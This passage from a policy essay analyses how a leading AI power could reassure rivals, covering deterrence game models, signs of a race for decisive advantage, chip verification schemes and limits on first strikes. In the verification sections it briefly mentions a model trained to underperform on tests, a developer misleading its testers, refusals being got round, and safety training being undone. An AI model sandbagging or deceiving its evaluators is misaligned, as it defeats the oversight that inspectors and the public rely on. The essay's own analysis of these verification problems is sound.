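Suppose the leader cannot find a penalty large enough to hold back an aggressive government. The rival then has to compare its loss from attacking, *c*, with its expected loss from waiting, which is *V* multiplied by the chance of domination. It should attack when that chance is greater than *c* ÷ *V*.

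If the rival would lose 20 in a war and 100 if dominated, the threshold is a 20 per cent chance of domination. A rival that puts the chance at 15 per cent expects to lose 15 by waiting, which is less than it would lose in a war. At 30 per cent it expects to lose 30 by waiting, so it attacks. The leader can therefore prevent an attack without winning its rival's trust, by bringing the rival's estimate below 20 per cent or keeping it there.

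The chance of domination that a rival will tolerate depends heavily on how much it expects to lose by attacking. If it expects a war to turn nuclear and puts its loss at 80, it will tolerate an 80 per cent chance of domination. But if it believes that an untraceable cyberattack could wreck the leader's programme with a loss of 2, it will tolerate only a 2 per cent chance, and hardly any reassurance could bring its estimate of the risk that low.

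Patell and Guest also argue that real adversaries will doubt whether a decisive advantage is possible, and whether the United States will get one, so they will need less reassurance about its intentions. The formal game leaves out this doubt, but it is easy to add. The chance of domination becomes the chance that the leader gets a decisive advantage, multiplied by the chance that it would use that advantage to dominate. If the rival thinks a decisive advantage is only 50 per cent likely, it can tolerate a 40 per cent chance of bad intent, because the chance of domination is then 20 per cent. If it thinks a decisive advantage is less than 20 per cent likely, it should not attack even if it is sure the leader has bad intentions.

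Fearon himself now doubts that AI will bring such an advantage over a nuclear power. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that a strike to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons would depend on thousands of uncertain steps going right, with no way to test the whole operation first. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb smuggled in beforehand. He points out that the United States still cannot safely invade North Korea, despite an enormous advantage in wealth and weapons.

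Others disagree. Delaney thinks that a country which developed superintelligence alone would be more than 50 per cent likely to gain a decisive advantage, while a reader who had looked into the question put the chance below 10 per cent. With the costs used here, a government that agreed with Delaney would care a great deal about its rival's character, while one that agreed with the reader would have no reason to attack, whatever it thought of its rival. Leaders' beliefs are what count, as Karl Mueller notes in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. Even if Fearon is right about the technology, that will not prevent an attack by a government that has never accepted his argument.

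An attack may also fail, which the game does not allow for. If an attack has only an even chance of stopping the leader's programme, and failure changes nothing else, the threshold doubles from 20 to 40 per cent. This further extension of the model is one way to account for Leventoğlu and Slantchev's objection. A rival that expects only to delay the leader has less to gain from attacking.

Multiplying the two chances also shows how reassurance can backfire. Patell and Guest warn that new American rules for weapons designed with AI might give the impression that such weapons were on the way. Suppose a rival thinks a decisive advantage is 50 per cent likely and bad intent 40 per cent likely, which puts the chance of domination at 20 per cent, exactly at the threshold. A sincere public pledge of restraint lowers its estimate of bad intent to 30 per cent, but also convinces it that American officials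 take the prospect of a decisive advantage seriously, so it raises its estimate of that advantage to 70 per cent. The chance of domination is now 21 per cent, so the rival has more reason to attack than it did before the pledge.

In both the game and its extensions, anything short of domination is harmless. Fearon's original argument was about losses smaller than domination. Suppose even a restrained leader would use its lead to impose terms of trade that left the rival 25 worse off. War would leave the rival only 20 worse off, so it attacks, even though it is certain it would survive. Beijing's complaints about slow containment are closer to this case than to outright domination.

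### Penalties that shrink and leaders who change

Promises about powerful AI have a further weakness, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. A penalty has to hurt the leading state even after AI has made it much stronger and possibly much richer. If a state puts down a deposit worth 5 per cent of its national income and AI then makes its economy ten times larger, the deposit is worth only half a per cent of its income. The state may also find that domination is easier, or more profitable, than it expected.

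Damage to a state's reputation may shrink in the same way. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit. Other governments can normally punish a state the next time they deal with it, but only if there is a next time. In Fearon's example, two gunslingers would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Expecting to meet every day for years does not help, because the one who is shot cannot retaliate.

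Mueller argues that a state can reassure its rivals by staying vulnerable to punishment, but only if they believe they could hurt it badly enough to change its behaviour. Nuclear weapons meet this condition because a few warheads do so much damage. The ability to impose sanctions will not do much to reassure a rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent.

Patell and Guest think some penalties would remain. A country that might have been admired for its prosperity would instead have to rule over people who hated it, and its leaders might care about that. But Patell and Guest doubt that this would be enough by itself.

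The other weakness is the type shift problem. The leader may be restrained when it makes the promise and aggressive by the time it has the power to break it. An election or a coup can replace the people in charge, or they can change their minds as domination comes within reach. Patell and Guest suggest that adversaries may assume the worst because no official has ever held that much power, so there is no record to judge by.

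One of their appendices adds to the game a chance that a restrained leader becomes aggressive after the signal but before it acquires its advantage. If that chance is above *c* ÷ *V*, the rival attacks, even if it was certain that the leader was restrained at the start. With the numbers used here, the limit is again 20 per cent.

Suppose the rival thinks that a restrained government has an 8 per cent chance of turning aggressive each year, and will not turn back. The chance that it turns aggressive is about 15 per cent over two years and about 22 per cent over three. If the rival can tolerate the first risk but not the second, a president's promise of restraint could be good enough when the decisive advantage is two years away but not when it is three. In this respect a more distant danger is harder to give assurances about, although it also leaves more time to renew them.

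Small doubts about the leader's present and future intentions also add up, so a rival that would tolerate either doubt alone may not tolerate both. If the rival thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the leader is already aggressive, and a 12 per cent chance that a restrained leader will become aggressive, the total chance that the leader is or will become aggressive is nearly 21 per cent.

A penalty that would stop a leader who was aggressive from the start would also stop one who became aggressive later. Patell and Guest therefore seem too pessimistic in presenting changing types as a threat to tied hands in particular, if the penalty is as large as they require. The penalty could still fail if it was too small, or if the new leader wants domination more than anyone had allowed for. So a rival should prefer penalties that a new government cannot cancel, and worry less about the current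 president's character.

A promise of restraint may not have to last for ever. If an adversary expects to catch up in AI within a few years, or to find some other source of strength, it needs to believe in the leader's restraint only until then. Patell and Guest also recommend regular diplomacy, because a government that keeps repeating its assurances gives some evidence that its aims have not changed. The evidence is weak, since a government can easily give assurances it doesn't mean, but other governments would notice if the assurances suddenly stopped.

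### A rival that is nearly certain

When a rival is merely worried, quite modest evidence could meet the threshold. Suppose the rival accepts that the leader will get a decisive advantage, and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the leader is aggressive. To lower that estimate to 20 per cent, it needs evidence that is about 1.7 times as likely to come from a restrained leader as from an aggressive one.

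If the rival is already 95 per cent sure that the leader is aggressive, the evidence has to be 76 times as likely to come from a restrained leader as from an aggressive one. Even if the rival thinks a decisive advantage is only 50 per cent likely, and so can tolerate a 40 per cent chance that the leader is aggressive, the evidence still has to be about 29 times as likely to come from a restrained leader.

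For comparison, the delayed model release described earlier was at best four times as likely to come from a careful company as from a careless one. It would take four independent pieces of evidence of that strength to reduce a rival's suspicion from 95 per cent to below 20. Patell and Guest recommend combining several measures for this sort of reason. But signals from one government are rarely independent, and a suspicious rival knows that a leader prepared to fake one would probably fake the others.

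Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2020), in *The Price of Peace*, argue that people interpret costly signals through their existing beliefs, and tend to accept information that fits those beliefs and dismiss information that does not. Someone who is sure that Washington wants to dominate China can explain a costly American concession as a trick or a sign of weakness. The calculation above assumes that the rival weighs each piece of evidence fairly, so a rival that does not would need even stronger evidence. Mueller adds that reputations change slowly, and that foreign audiences can nearly always find some word or action that confirms their suspicions.

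More information could even make war more likely if what a state learns about its rival is alarming. Powell discusses Britain in the 1930s, when ministers did not know how much Hitler wanted and made a series of concessions to find out. By the time Germany had occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, they were becoming more confident that he wanted more than they would accept. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him".

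Evidence of good intentions is unlikely to reassure a rival that is nearly certain the leader's intentions are bad. Patell and Guest accept that their measures would probably not fully reassure an adversary that expected the United States both to gain a decisive advantage and to use it. A large enough penalty could still reassure such a rival, because it would deter even an aggressive leader. The rival would not have to change its mind about the leader's character, but it would have to believe that the penalty is larger than anything the leader could gain. A Chinese analyst who takes literally Bessent's remark about China pulling away may doubt that any penalty is large enough.

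The rival might still change its mind about whether a decisive advantage is possible. Even if it is 95 per cent sure of bad intent, it should wait as long as it puts the chance of such an advantage below about 21 per cent. The rival can do much to lower that chance itself. Fearon suggests isolating nuclear command systems from outside networks, using decoys, and finding new ways to deliver a warhead, though he warns that a race to restore deterrence would also be dangerous. The leading state could help by not trying to defeat these precautions, which would be a real sacrifice for armed forces that have spent decades learning to track other countries' submarines.

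## Signs that a state is or is not seeking decisive advantage

A government that can't rely on a rival's promises can still watch what the rival does. It might look for a national AI project, new data centres or attempts to track the government's missile submarines. Whether this makes anyone safer depends on how the government would respond if it learned that its rival was holding back. It might hold back too, or it might take the chance to get ahead.

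### Would good news stop the race?

Katzke and Futerman think it would. They describe the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather that nobody raced but will race if it expects the other to. They illustrate this with a table of payoffs in which mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and mutual racing is worth 1. The table gives 2 to a state that holds back alone and 0 to a state that races alone, but these values must be the wrong way round. As printed, a state would do better to hold back even if its rival was racing, which contradicts the text of the paper. The corrected payoffs for one state are:

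| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

Suppose the state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *t*. On average, holding back is worth 10*t* and racing is worth 2*t* + (1 − *t*) = 1 + *t*. Holding back is better when *t* is above one in nine, so even a very distrustful government would hold back.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the trust a state needs falls as the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing widens. But that gap alone doesn't determine how much trust is needed, because the state also has to compare what it loses by holding back while its rival races with what it loses by racing while its rival holds back. Suppose racing alone is worth 9 instead of 2, and being left behind is worth −9 because it means subjugation. Mutual restraint is still worth 10 and mutual racing 1, but the state now has to be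 91 per cent sure that its rival will hold back. Katzke and Futerman could reply that racing alone would never be worth 9, because it invites attack, makes loss of control more likely and could destroy democracy in the country that wins.

The less hopeful view is that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. If so, reassurance alone can't help, because a government certain of its rival's restraint would still race. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), concludes that the race is a prisoner's dilemma only under certain conditions.

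In their model, two countries each choose between ordinary development and accelerated development, which neglects safety. One of them will be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. It gets a reward *A*, and the other gets *B*. A country that holds back alone has a chance *x*, below one half, of coming first. If either country accelerates, both suffer a shared loss from the added risk of disaster. Accelerating raises a country's expected reward by (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*). If this gain is larger than the shared loss, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, the race is a coordination game, which has the same structure as the trust dilemma.

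For example, if the rewards are 100 and 20 and *x* is 20 per cent, the gain from accelerating is 24. With a shared cost of 10, both countries will race. With a shared cost of 40, each will hold back if it thinks the other is more than 60 per cent likely (24 ÷ 40) to do the same.

The two accounts differ mainly over how dangerous racing is. The RAND model assumes that both countries judge the danger the same way, and if only one of them takes it seriously, the other will race anyway.

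Some evidence suggests that governments act on what they expect from each other. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) observed in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that lawmakers in both the United States and China seemed to be retreating from stricter AI rules, as each government tried not to fall behind the other.

Even in a prisoner's dilemma, watching a rival can help if the race lasts for years. Suppose the shared cost is 10, as in the first example, and AGI has a 20 per cent chance of arriving each year. The two countries agree to hold back, and each will race permanently if it catches the other cheating. A country that cheats will eventually bear the shared cost of 10, but it gains 24 only if AGI arrives before the other notices. If cheating goes unnoticed for two years, the chance of that is 36 per cent and the expected gain is 8.6, which is less than the shared cost. If it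 goes unnoticed for three years, the chance is 49 per cent and the expected gain is 11.7, which is more. Whether cheating is worthwhile in this case therefore depends on how quickly the other country can spot it. This example leaves out the income that countries earn from AI along the way, which the RAND model includes.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, is less encouraging. It starts from a prisoner's dilemma that ends in mutual sabotage. In its models, repeated interaction makes the rivalry worse, and cooperation becomes possible only once Root adds shared risks that build up over time.

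### Data centres, contracts and export controls

A sign is useful only if a state seeking a decisive advantage is more likely to show it than a state that wants prosperity, ordinary defence and perhaps a modest lead.

New data centres and power stations are the easiest sign to see, since satellites can photograph them, but a state that isn't seeking decisive advantage would build them too. Abraham and colleagues cite an estimate that AI could be worth as much as $17–26 trillion a year to the world economy, which is reason enough to build. A sudden build-out far beyond what customers could use would be more suspicious, but AI companies normally build ahead of demand.

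Chinese policy shows how hard it is to separate the two motives. According to an article from the Jamestown Foundation (2025), an American research group, the Chinese state builds computing centres and funds research, and expects companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance to use the results on a large scale. The article argues that the Communist Party regards wide use and frontier research as supporting each other, contrary to the common view that China cares only about practical applications. If so, an American analyst can't infer much from the size of a Chinese computing centre or the number of ordinary products that run on it. The share of its chips that train new models would be more informative, but outsiders can't see that.

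Military contracts are also weak evidence, because almost any armed force that could buy good AI would do so, if only for translation and logistics. Patell and Guest note that in July 2025 the Pentagon announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. This is tiny compared with the $200 billion a year of private AI investment in a forecast that Abraham and colleagues cite.

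The largest suppliers of AI to China's military are mostly established ones. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, found that 11 of the 15 organisations with the most AI-related military awards were state-owned companies or research institutions tied to the defence sector. That might slightly reassure an American who thinks Alibaba is building weapons, but not one who thinks the army can take whatever it wants from Alibaba without a contract.

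Export controls on chips are better evidence that a state wants to stay ahead than that it wants to dominate. A government that only wanted to keep advanced chips out of a rival's weapons would impose them too. Their timing may also be misleading. Xiao's Columbia University doctoral dissertation, *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*, argues that states tend to impose economic sanctions when they are about to lose their leverage, not when it is greatest. On this account, Washington restricted chip exports because China was getting close to making its own, so the controls need not mean that Americans expected a decisive breakthrough.

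A state could make its export controls clearer evidence of its aims by narrowing them. Baker and colleagues point out that American controls block harmless uses along with military ones, and that blanket bans might be unnecessary if exporters could verify how buyers used the chips. A government that offered to sell chips on those terms would give some evidence that it was worried about weapons and did not simply want to hold the other country back. Refusing to sell even when it could verify how the chips were used would suggest that it did want to hold the other country back.

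### National projects and secrecy

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. If the United States adopted this plan, Beijing would have good reason to worry. Barnett and Scher (2025) write in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that in such a project the government might bring in other AI developers, try to keep its lead, and eventually turn that lead into unilateral control over AI development worldwide.

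A state that is not seeking decisive advantage could also centralise its AI development. Barnett and Scher, who oppose a national project, accept that one would make safeguards easier to apply and keep dangerous models away from terrorists. They also expect governments, whatever their aims, to become more involved as AI grows more important. Other states would therefore learn more from how a project was run than from its existence. A project that took the best researchers and most of the chips away from commercial work, and had no published limits on military use, would be hard to explain as a safety measure.

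The absence of a national project is not very reassuring, because governments can buy what they need from companies or take control of them later. A cautious state might also prefer to spread its work across several companies because, as Katzke and Futerman point out, a centralised project is easier to destroy in a single attack.

Even a developer with peaceful aims will restrict access to its buildings and code, because spies or criminals might otherwise steal its models. Hiding technical details is therefore weak evidence of bad intent. Hiding a project's existence or size would be much stronger evidence, because a state can disclose those facts without revealing how its models work.

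### Work against nuclear deterrents

The strongest evidence that a state is seeking decisive advantage would be an effort to use AI against another country's nuclear forces. A state might try to track missile submarines and mobile launchers, break into the systems that carry launch orders, or build missile defences large enough to stop a full retaliation. A country that wanted only prosperity and a modest lead would have little use for all of these together.

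A state that is not seeking decisive advantage might still want some of the capabilities that could help provide it. Navies hunt submarines to protect their own ships, and a small missile defence can guard against an accidental launch or an attack by a minor nuclear power. Scale is important because a system that can stop ten missiles does not threaten a country with hundreds, but one that can stop hundreds does, whatever the government's reasons for building it.

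Nuclear powers already have some agreed language for showing that they are not seeking decisive advantage. In a 1990 joint statement, the United States and the Soviet Union spoke of removing incentives for a first nuclear strike and giving priority to "highly survivable systems", meaning weapons that such a strike could not reliably destroy. Katzke and Futerman add that Chinese strategists have a related idea of "asymmetric strategic stability", which depends on each side remaining vulnerable to the other. A state could apply these ideas to AI by choosing not to build certain capabilities. According to Patell and Guest, the United States sometimes did this in the Cold War, shaping its nuclear forces for stability rather than the ability to win.

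This is also some of the most secret work that armed forces do. A rival will see the missile interceptors but probably not the software that looks for its submarines, and it can't easily confirm that a cancelled programme has stopped.

### Saying that one means to win

Public statements are easier to observe. A foreign analyst could quote several, including President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins". In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that a coalition of democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and wrote of an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed. The same year, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that those with superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't".

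Chinese officers have written in similar terms. The Government of Canada's *Chinese military innovation in emerging technologies* quotes Xiao Tianliang, then vice-commandant of China's National Defence University, who expected that the first to master disruptive technologies would "seize the decisive strategic opportunity in military development". He was describing American strategy, but a reader in Washington could easily take his words as advice to China.

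A frightened state would talk this way too. People who want the United States to race usually say it must do so to stop an authoritarian rival from getting there first, and many probably mean it. Some also have domestic reasons to exaggerate the threat. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes OpenAI's warning to the American government about a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". It argues that equating leadership in AI with national security makes a nearly irresistible case against regulation. A company may therefore talk about China because it wants fewer rules.

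A government's statements are more informative when they are specific. "Winning" could mean selling the most software or setting technical standards, while "military superiority" is the outcome that rivals fear. But a government planning a surprise would have good reason to keep quiet, so public talk of victory does little to distinguish an aggressive state from an anxious one.

Such talk can still do harm, even when it is meant for voters at home. In a trust dilemma, a state races because it expects its rival to race, so a speech can leave a foreign government with too little trust to hold back. Calmer statements may not restore that trust, because a suspicious government can dismiss them, as Beijing dismissed the American executives' call for a slower pace.

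### Companies as arms of the state

Much of this evidence concerns companies, which foreign governments may not distinguish from the state. In 2016 Google DeepMind released AlphaGo, an AI system that played the board game Go better than the best humans. Xiao studied how the Chinese military reacted, using more than 11,000 of its publications and a technique called synthetic control. This technique combines several comparison series into one that closely follows the trend of interest before an event. The difference between the actual trend and the combined series after the event is an estimate of the event's effect.

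Xiao found that AlphaGo was a "Sputnik moment" that led the military to publish much more about AI. In a passage that Patell and Guest quote, Xiao reports that the military researchers who wrote these texts consistently connected DeepMind's abilities with American power and saw private firms' capabilities "as an extension of state capabilities". Yet AlphaGo was a program for playing a board game, and DeepMind was a London laboratory that an American company had bought.

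This is good evidence of what military researchers wrote, but weaker evidence of what Chinese leaders believed. A researcher who wants funding has a reason to describe a foreign breakthrough as a threat. The reaction is also ten years old, and Chinese analysts now know far more about American AI companies.

Still, a government can't assume that its rival will treat a company's product launch as ordinary business. Patell and Guest add that adversaries may believe the American government has close ties to its AI companies even if it doesn't. The companies encourage this belief when they present themselves as instruments of national security. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* finds such language in both Google's and OpenAI's submissions to the government.

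Americans have at least as much reason to view Chinese companies this way, given the division of labour that Jamestown describes. A government that wanted to correct the impression could publish what it buys from AI companies, for what purposes, and what powers it has to take over their models. This would be more persuasive than saying the companies are private.

### Proving that something is absent

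A state that really isn't racing will want to prove it. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its research on verification explains that others would need to know where the AI chips are, how they are used, and what the AI systems trained on them can do. Baker and colleagues divide the job into four claims that a state would have to support:

- its declared models and their outputs were produced in the way it says;
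- those models pass the agreed tests;
- all use of its known AI data centres is accounted for;
- it has no hidden data centres, and no large scattered collections of chips that could do the same work.

All four must hold, and a state that cheats will choose whichever is easiest to fake. If inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of catching a violation of any of the first three but only a 30 per cent chance of finding a hidden data centre, the state will build a hidden data centre, and the chance of detecting its cheating will be 30 per cent.

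Even when inspectors know about a system, they can show that it failed a particular test of its ability to attack computer networks, but not that it has no dangerous uses, because nobody can list them all in advance. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, also warn that a developer could train a model to do badly on tests, and that ruling this out without exposing secrets is very hard. Many abilities also have both good and bad uses. A model that looks for flaws in software does much the same work whether its owner wants to repair them or exploit them.

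A rival can test the products that companies sell to the public without permission. But it learns nothing this way about models that a developer keeps for internal deployment. Baker and colleagues also note that a dishonest developer might recognise the tester and give misleading answers.

Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic. They argue that states could easily tell superintelligence projects apart from most civilian AI, since the projects would need the very largest data centres, and could monitor them without looking into everything else. This was plausible in 2024 but is less so now. Leading companies openly aim to build superhuman AI, and they use the same data centres, staff and models to sell ordinary services. An inspector would find a commercial business and a possible superintelligence project in the same building. Katzke and Futerman also accept that monitoring would become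 harder if developers could train models across many sites or with far fewer chips.

### What inspectors could check now

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four claims. States could start using the three that depend on people fairly soon: programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. Satellite images and public records can support them.

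These methods work better against large projects than small ones. Suppose each person who knows about a secret project has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one person reports it that year is about 87 per cent if 200 people are involved, but 18 per cent if 20 are. The real chances are probably lower, by an unknown amount, because a government would pick loyal staff and threaten them.

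Two more layers would use equipment attached to the outside of AI chips. In the first, network taps would record data passing between chips so that inspectors could compare it with the declared work. The second would use sensors such as power meters. Inspectors would check parts of the declared work by re-running them on computers that both sides trusted, then use the power readings to estimate the data centre's total computing. If the declared work accounted for much less than that total, the state would have to explain the rest.

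The remaining layer uses security features inside the chips. Some are already common because they protect customers against hackers. But Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around both the internal features and the external devices until engineers solve a long list of problems, such as detecting code written to fool the checks.

The scheme also covers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. It could perhaps detect a secret attempt to train a leading model, but it was not designed to catch a small team using an existing model to plan an attack on nuclear command systems, or a developer whose AI had quietly found a much cheaper way to train its successor.

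*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines several possible agreements to see how much verification would survive unfavourable conditions. The report deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, according to IAPS, a think tank whose staff contributed to it. In *AI Verification* (April 2026), Harack argues that new tools could make agreements credible without requiring states or companies to reveal their secrets.

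### Guarantees built into chips

The most ambitious proposal is to make chips that can prove how their owners have used them. Petrie and colleagues would seal each AI chip, or a group of them, in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors all the data and instructions going in and out. This "guarantee processor" could issue a signed statement, for example that a model's training used less than a certain amount of computing, without revealing the exact amount or anything else about the model. If someone tried to open the case, it would erase the secret key needed to sign such statements and could disable the chip for good.

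A state could use these chips to show that it had never trained a model above an agreed size on them, or that its civilian models ran only in known civilian data centres. The chips could also enforce rules, such as blocking a very large training run until several countries had approved it. If changing the rules needed the signatures of several governments, a new president could not cancel them alone, which would help promises outlast the leaders who make them.

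However, a sealed chip provides assurance only about itself. A state might keep older chips or secretly make new ones without the extra processor, so inspectors would still have to search for hidden data centres. A country with its own chip factories could also leave the arrangement gradually by going back to ordinary chips. Both sides would have to trust the design and the factories, which is why Petrie and colleagues want the design to be public. They expect development to take several years.

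### How good the checks need to be

Verification only has to raise a government's trust above the level at which holding back makes sense. It does not have to be perfect, as Katzke and Futerman emphasise. In the second RAND example, a government needs to be 60 per cent sure that its rival is holding back. Suppose an honest rival always passes inspection. If the government starts out 50 per cent sure, an inspection with a one-in-three chance of catching a cheat is good enough. If it starts out only 20 per cent sure, the inspection needs an 83 per cent chance.

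If the government thinks that being left behind means subjugation, and so needs to be 91 per cent sure that its rival is not cheating, it must have about a 90 per cent chance of catching a cheat, even if it initially thought cheating was only as likely as not. Interviews, whistleblowers and satellites might meet the lowest of these standards today, at least for large projects, but they probably could not meet the other two.

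The speed of detection also matters. Petrie and colleagues calculate that an agreement would be stable if other states caught a cheat before its chance of winning rose above 75 per cent. They assume that states see at least a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe from uncoordinated development, and don't think winning would be much more than one and a half times as good as keeping the existing balance of power. That last assumption is unlikely to hold for a government that thinks "nothing else would matter" if its rival won.

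## Pledges not to dominate and to share the benefits

A state that leads in AI can make two different promises to its rivals. A non-domination pledge is the promise, discussed earlier, not to threaten another state's survival. Benefit sharing means giving other states part of what AI produces, such as money, medicines or the use of the models themselves. A state could keep either promise while breaking the other. For example, it could conquer a country and still provide AI medical care to the people there, or it could threaten no one and share none of its useful models.

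Non-domination pledges address the fear that one state will gain a decisive advantage. Benefit sharing addresses the worry in Beijing that the United States will use a long lead in chips to hold other countries back over time. Neither measure makes an accident or a loss of control less likely, and sharing could make both more likely by giving more people access to powerful models.

Sharing could also weaken the reasons for racing. In the RAND model described earlier, the temptation to accelerate depends on the gap between the winner's reward and the loser's. With rewards of 100 and 20, accelerating was worth 24, more than the shared cost of 10. If the winner had to hand over 25, the rewards would be 75 and 45. Accelerating would then be worth only 9, less than the shared cost, so the race would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma. Each country would still have to be 90 per cent sure that the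 other was holding back before holding back itself, but that threshold would fall to 30 per cent if the winner had to hand over 35. Sharing only has this effect if the rewards can be transferred and the loser believes the winner will transfer them.

### Declarations and model specifications

The United States has already promised to respect other countries' sovereignty, in the UN Charter and in the 1972 Shanghai Communiqué with China. A new declaration on AI would add little unless it was more specific. A promise never to break into another country's nuclear command systems, for example, would be harder to reinterpret later. Patell and Guest suggest a formal policy against first strikes, by which they mean attacks, nuclear or not, that aim to prevent or severely limit retaliation. A president could set out this policy in a national security memorandum, but the next president could withdraw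 it just as easily.

A more unusual idea is to build the promise into the AI. A model specification is a document that sets out how a model should behave, and the developer trains the model to follow it. If American specifications included respect for sovereignty, a model might refuse to help plan a disarming attack even if a general asked. The government could add rules for its own use of AI, such as a public procedure for changing the specification and strict limits on who could use a model without the sovereignty rule.

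Training does not reliably make a model follow its specification, and users often find ways round a refusal. Anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can also undo this training cheaply, and the armed forces would presumably hold the weights of any model they relied on. A Chinese inspector who watched a model refuse would therefore not know whether the Pentagon's copy would still refuse the next day.

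It is also unclear what the rule would forbid. In the Shanghai Communiqué, the United States said it did not challenge the view that Taiwan is part of China, but it has kept selling arms to Taiwan. A model trained to respect sovereignty would have to treat helping to defend the island as either allowed or forbidden. Beijing would call it forbidden, but if the model treated it that way, an American commander would want the model retrained.

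Developers could instead try to leave dangerous abilities out of a model. Patell and Guest point out that these abilities may appear anyway as models become more generally capable, so developers would have to remove them deliberately. Even a model with no knowledge of weapons could speed up sensor research that a navy could then use to find submarines. A restriction broad enough to prevent this would also rule out much useful science.

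### Laws against a surprise attack

Congress could make it harder for a president to launch a first strike. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents often order limited attacks without its approval. Under the War Powers Resolution, they must report to Congress within 48 hours and normally end the fighting within 60 days, but a disarming cyberattack might be over in an hour. Earlier administrations have also read the rules narrowly, arguing that the 2011 air strikes on Libya were not "hostilities" and that the 2018 air strikes on Syria were not war in the constitutional sense.

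Patell and Guest want Congress to require consultation beforehand, but they warn that the wording would need care. A 2014 bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, or that the president expected to last that long. An attack by AI-designed weapons that needed no soldiers and ended within hours could have fallen outside the bill on both counts. Congress did not pass that bill, or two related ones from 2021 and 2023.

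The rules on covert action also have loopholes. A president must normally tell the intelligence committees of Congress before an operation starts. In "extraordinary circumstances", the president can tell only eight senior members, and can keep notice limited to them after 180 days by declaring that the circumstances continue. A president who gives no advance notice must inform the committees "in a timely fashion", and Congress and the White House have disagreed about what that means. Patell and Guest suggest setting a fixed deadline for this late notice and dropping the 180-day exception. They would also end the practice of telling only a handful of people in Congress about the most secret weapons programmes, at least for weapons that AI helped to design.

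These changes need no new technology, and foreign governments could read the statutes for themselves. But those governments could not attend the briefings, and consultation only gives Congress a chance to object. If AI offered a quick and painless victory over China, many members might favour pursuing it. A Chinese government that wanted to reassure Washington would gain even less from such laws, because few Americans would believe that China's legislature could restrain the Communist Party's leaders.

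### Chips abroad, defensive weapons and automatic penalties

Other measures would penalize breaking a pledge, or make it physically difficult to break one. Patell and Guest call these speculative and think the United States would be very unlikely to accept them today.

The leading state could leave collateral with a third country to back its pledge. Money works badly for this because the holder must eventually return it, and an aggressive state could wait until then to attack. AI chips could stay abroad indefinitely because their owner can train and run models on them remotely. The United States would house a large number of chips in a country it did not control, and that country could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its pledge.

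Losing the deposit would have to outweigh the gain from domination, which may be enormous. Patell and Guest consider increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. But a government about to dominate the world seems very unlikely to stop for fear of losing an artefact, even the original Declaration of Independence.

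The leader could also try to take its chips back by force. The host could destroy them as soon as it saw an attack on the rival, so the leader would have to strike both countries at once. But losing the chips would not deter the leader much if it no longer needed them after winning. They would be a better safeguard if the attack depended on models running on them, because the host could then stop it partway through. The leader's armed forces would therefore be the most reluctant to agree. The host would also have to be willing to confront a superpower, and have good enough security to keep other countries' spies away from the models.

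States could also build weapons that work only in defence, which the engineer Eric Drexler discussed in 1987 under the name "active shields". Sensors and software would keep such a weapon locked until they detected an attack. Nuclear powers already put locks on their warheads, but these stop unauthorised officers from firing, not the government. Rivals would have to be sure that the locks on an active shield were real and that its owner had few weapons without them. The owner might unlock the weapon by feeding it false evidence of an attack, and an enemy might disguise a real attack to keep it locked. A simpler rule, such as disabling a missile whenever it enters a named country's airspace, avoids much of this trouble because it depends only on the missile's location.

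Some defensive weapons would still be threatening. A missile interceptor fires only at incoming missiles, but it could block a rival's retaliation after a first strike.

With an automatic penalty, evidence of a first strike would trigger a mechanism that cut power to the attacker's military data centres or locked its AI systems. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a similar structure. Once a participant reported a serious breach to the UN Security Council, sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. But Iran was much weaker than the states enforcing that penalty, so we can learn little from it about whether an automatic penalty could restrain the strongest state in the world.

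A false alarm could be disastrous. An enemy could fake evidence of a first strike to switch off its opponent's defences. A mechanism with a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm each year has almost a 10 per cent chance of crippling its owner within ten years. An override would reduce that risk, but a government that had decided to attack could use it too.

### Systems that build their successors

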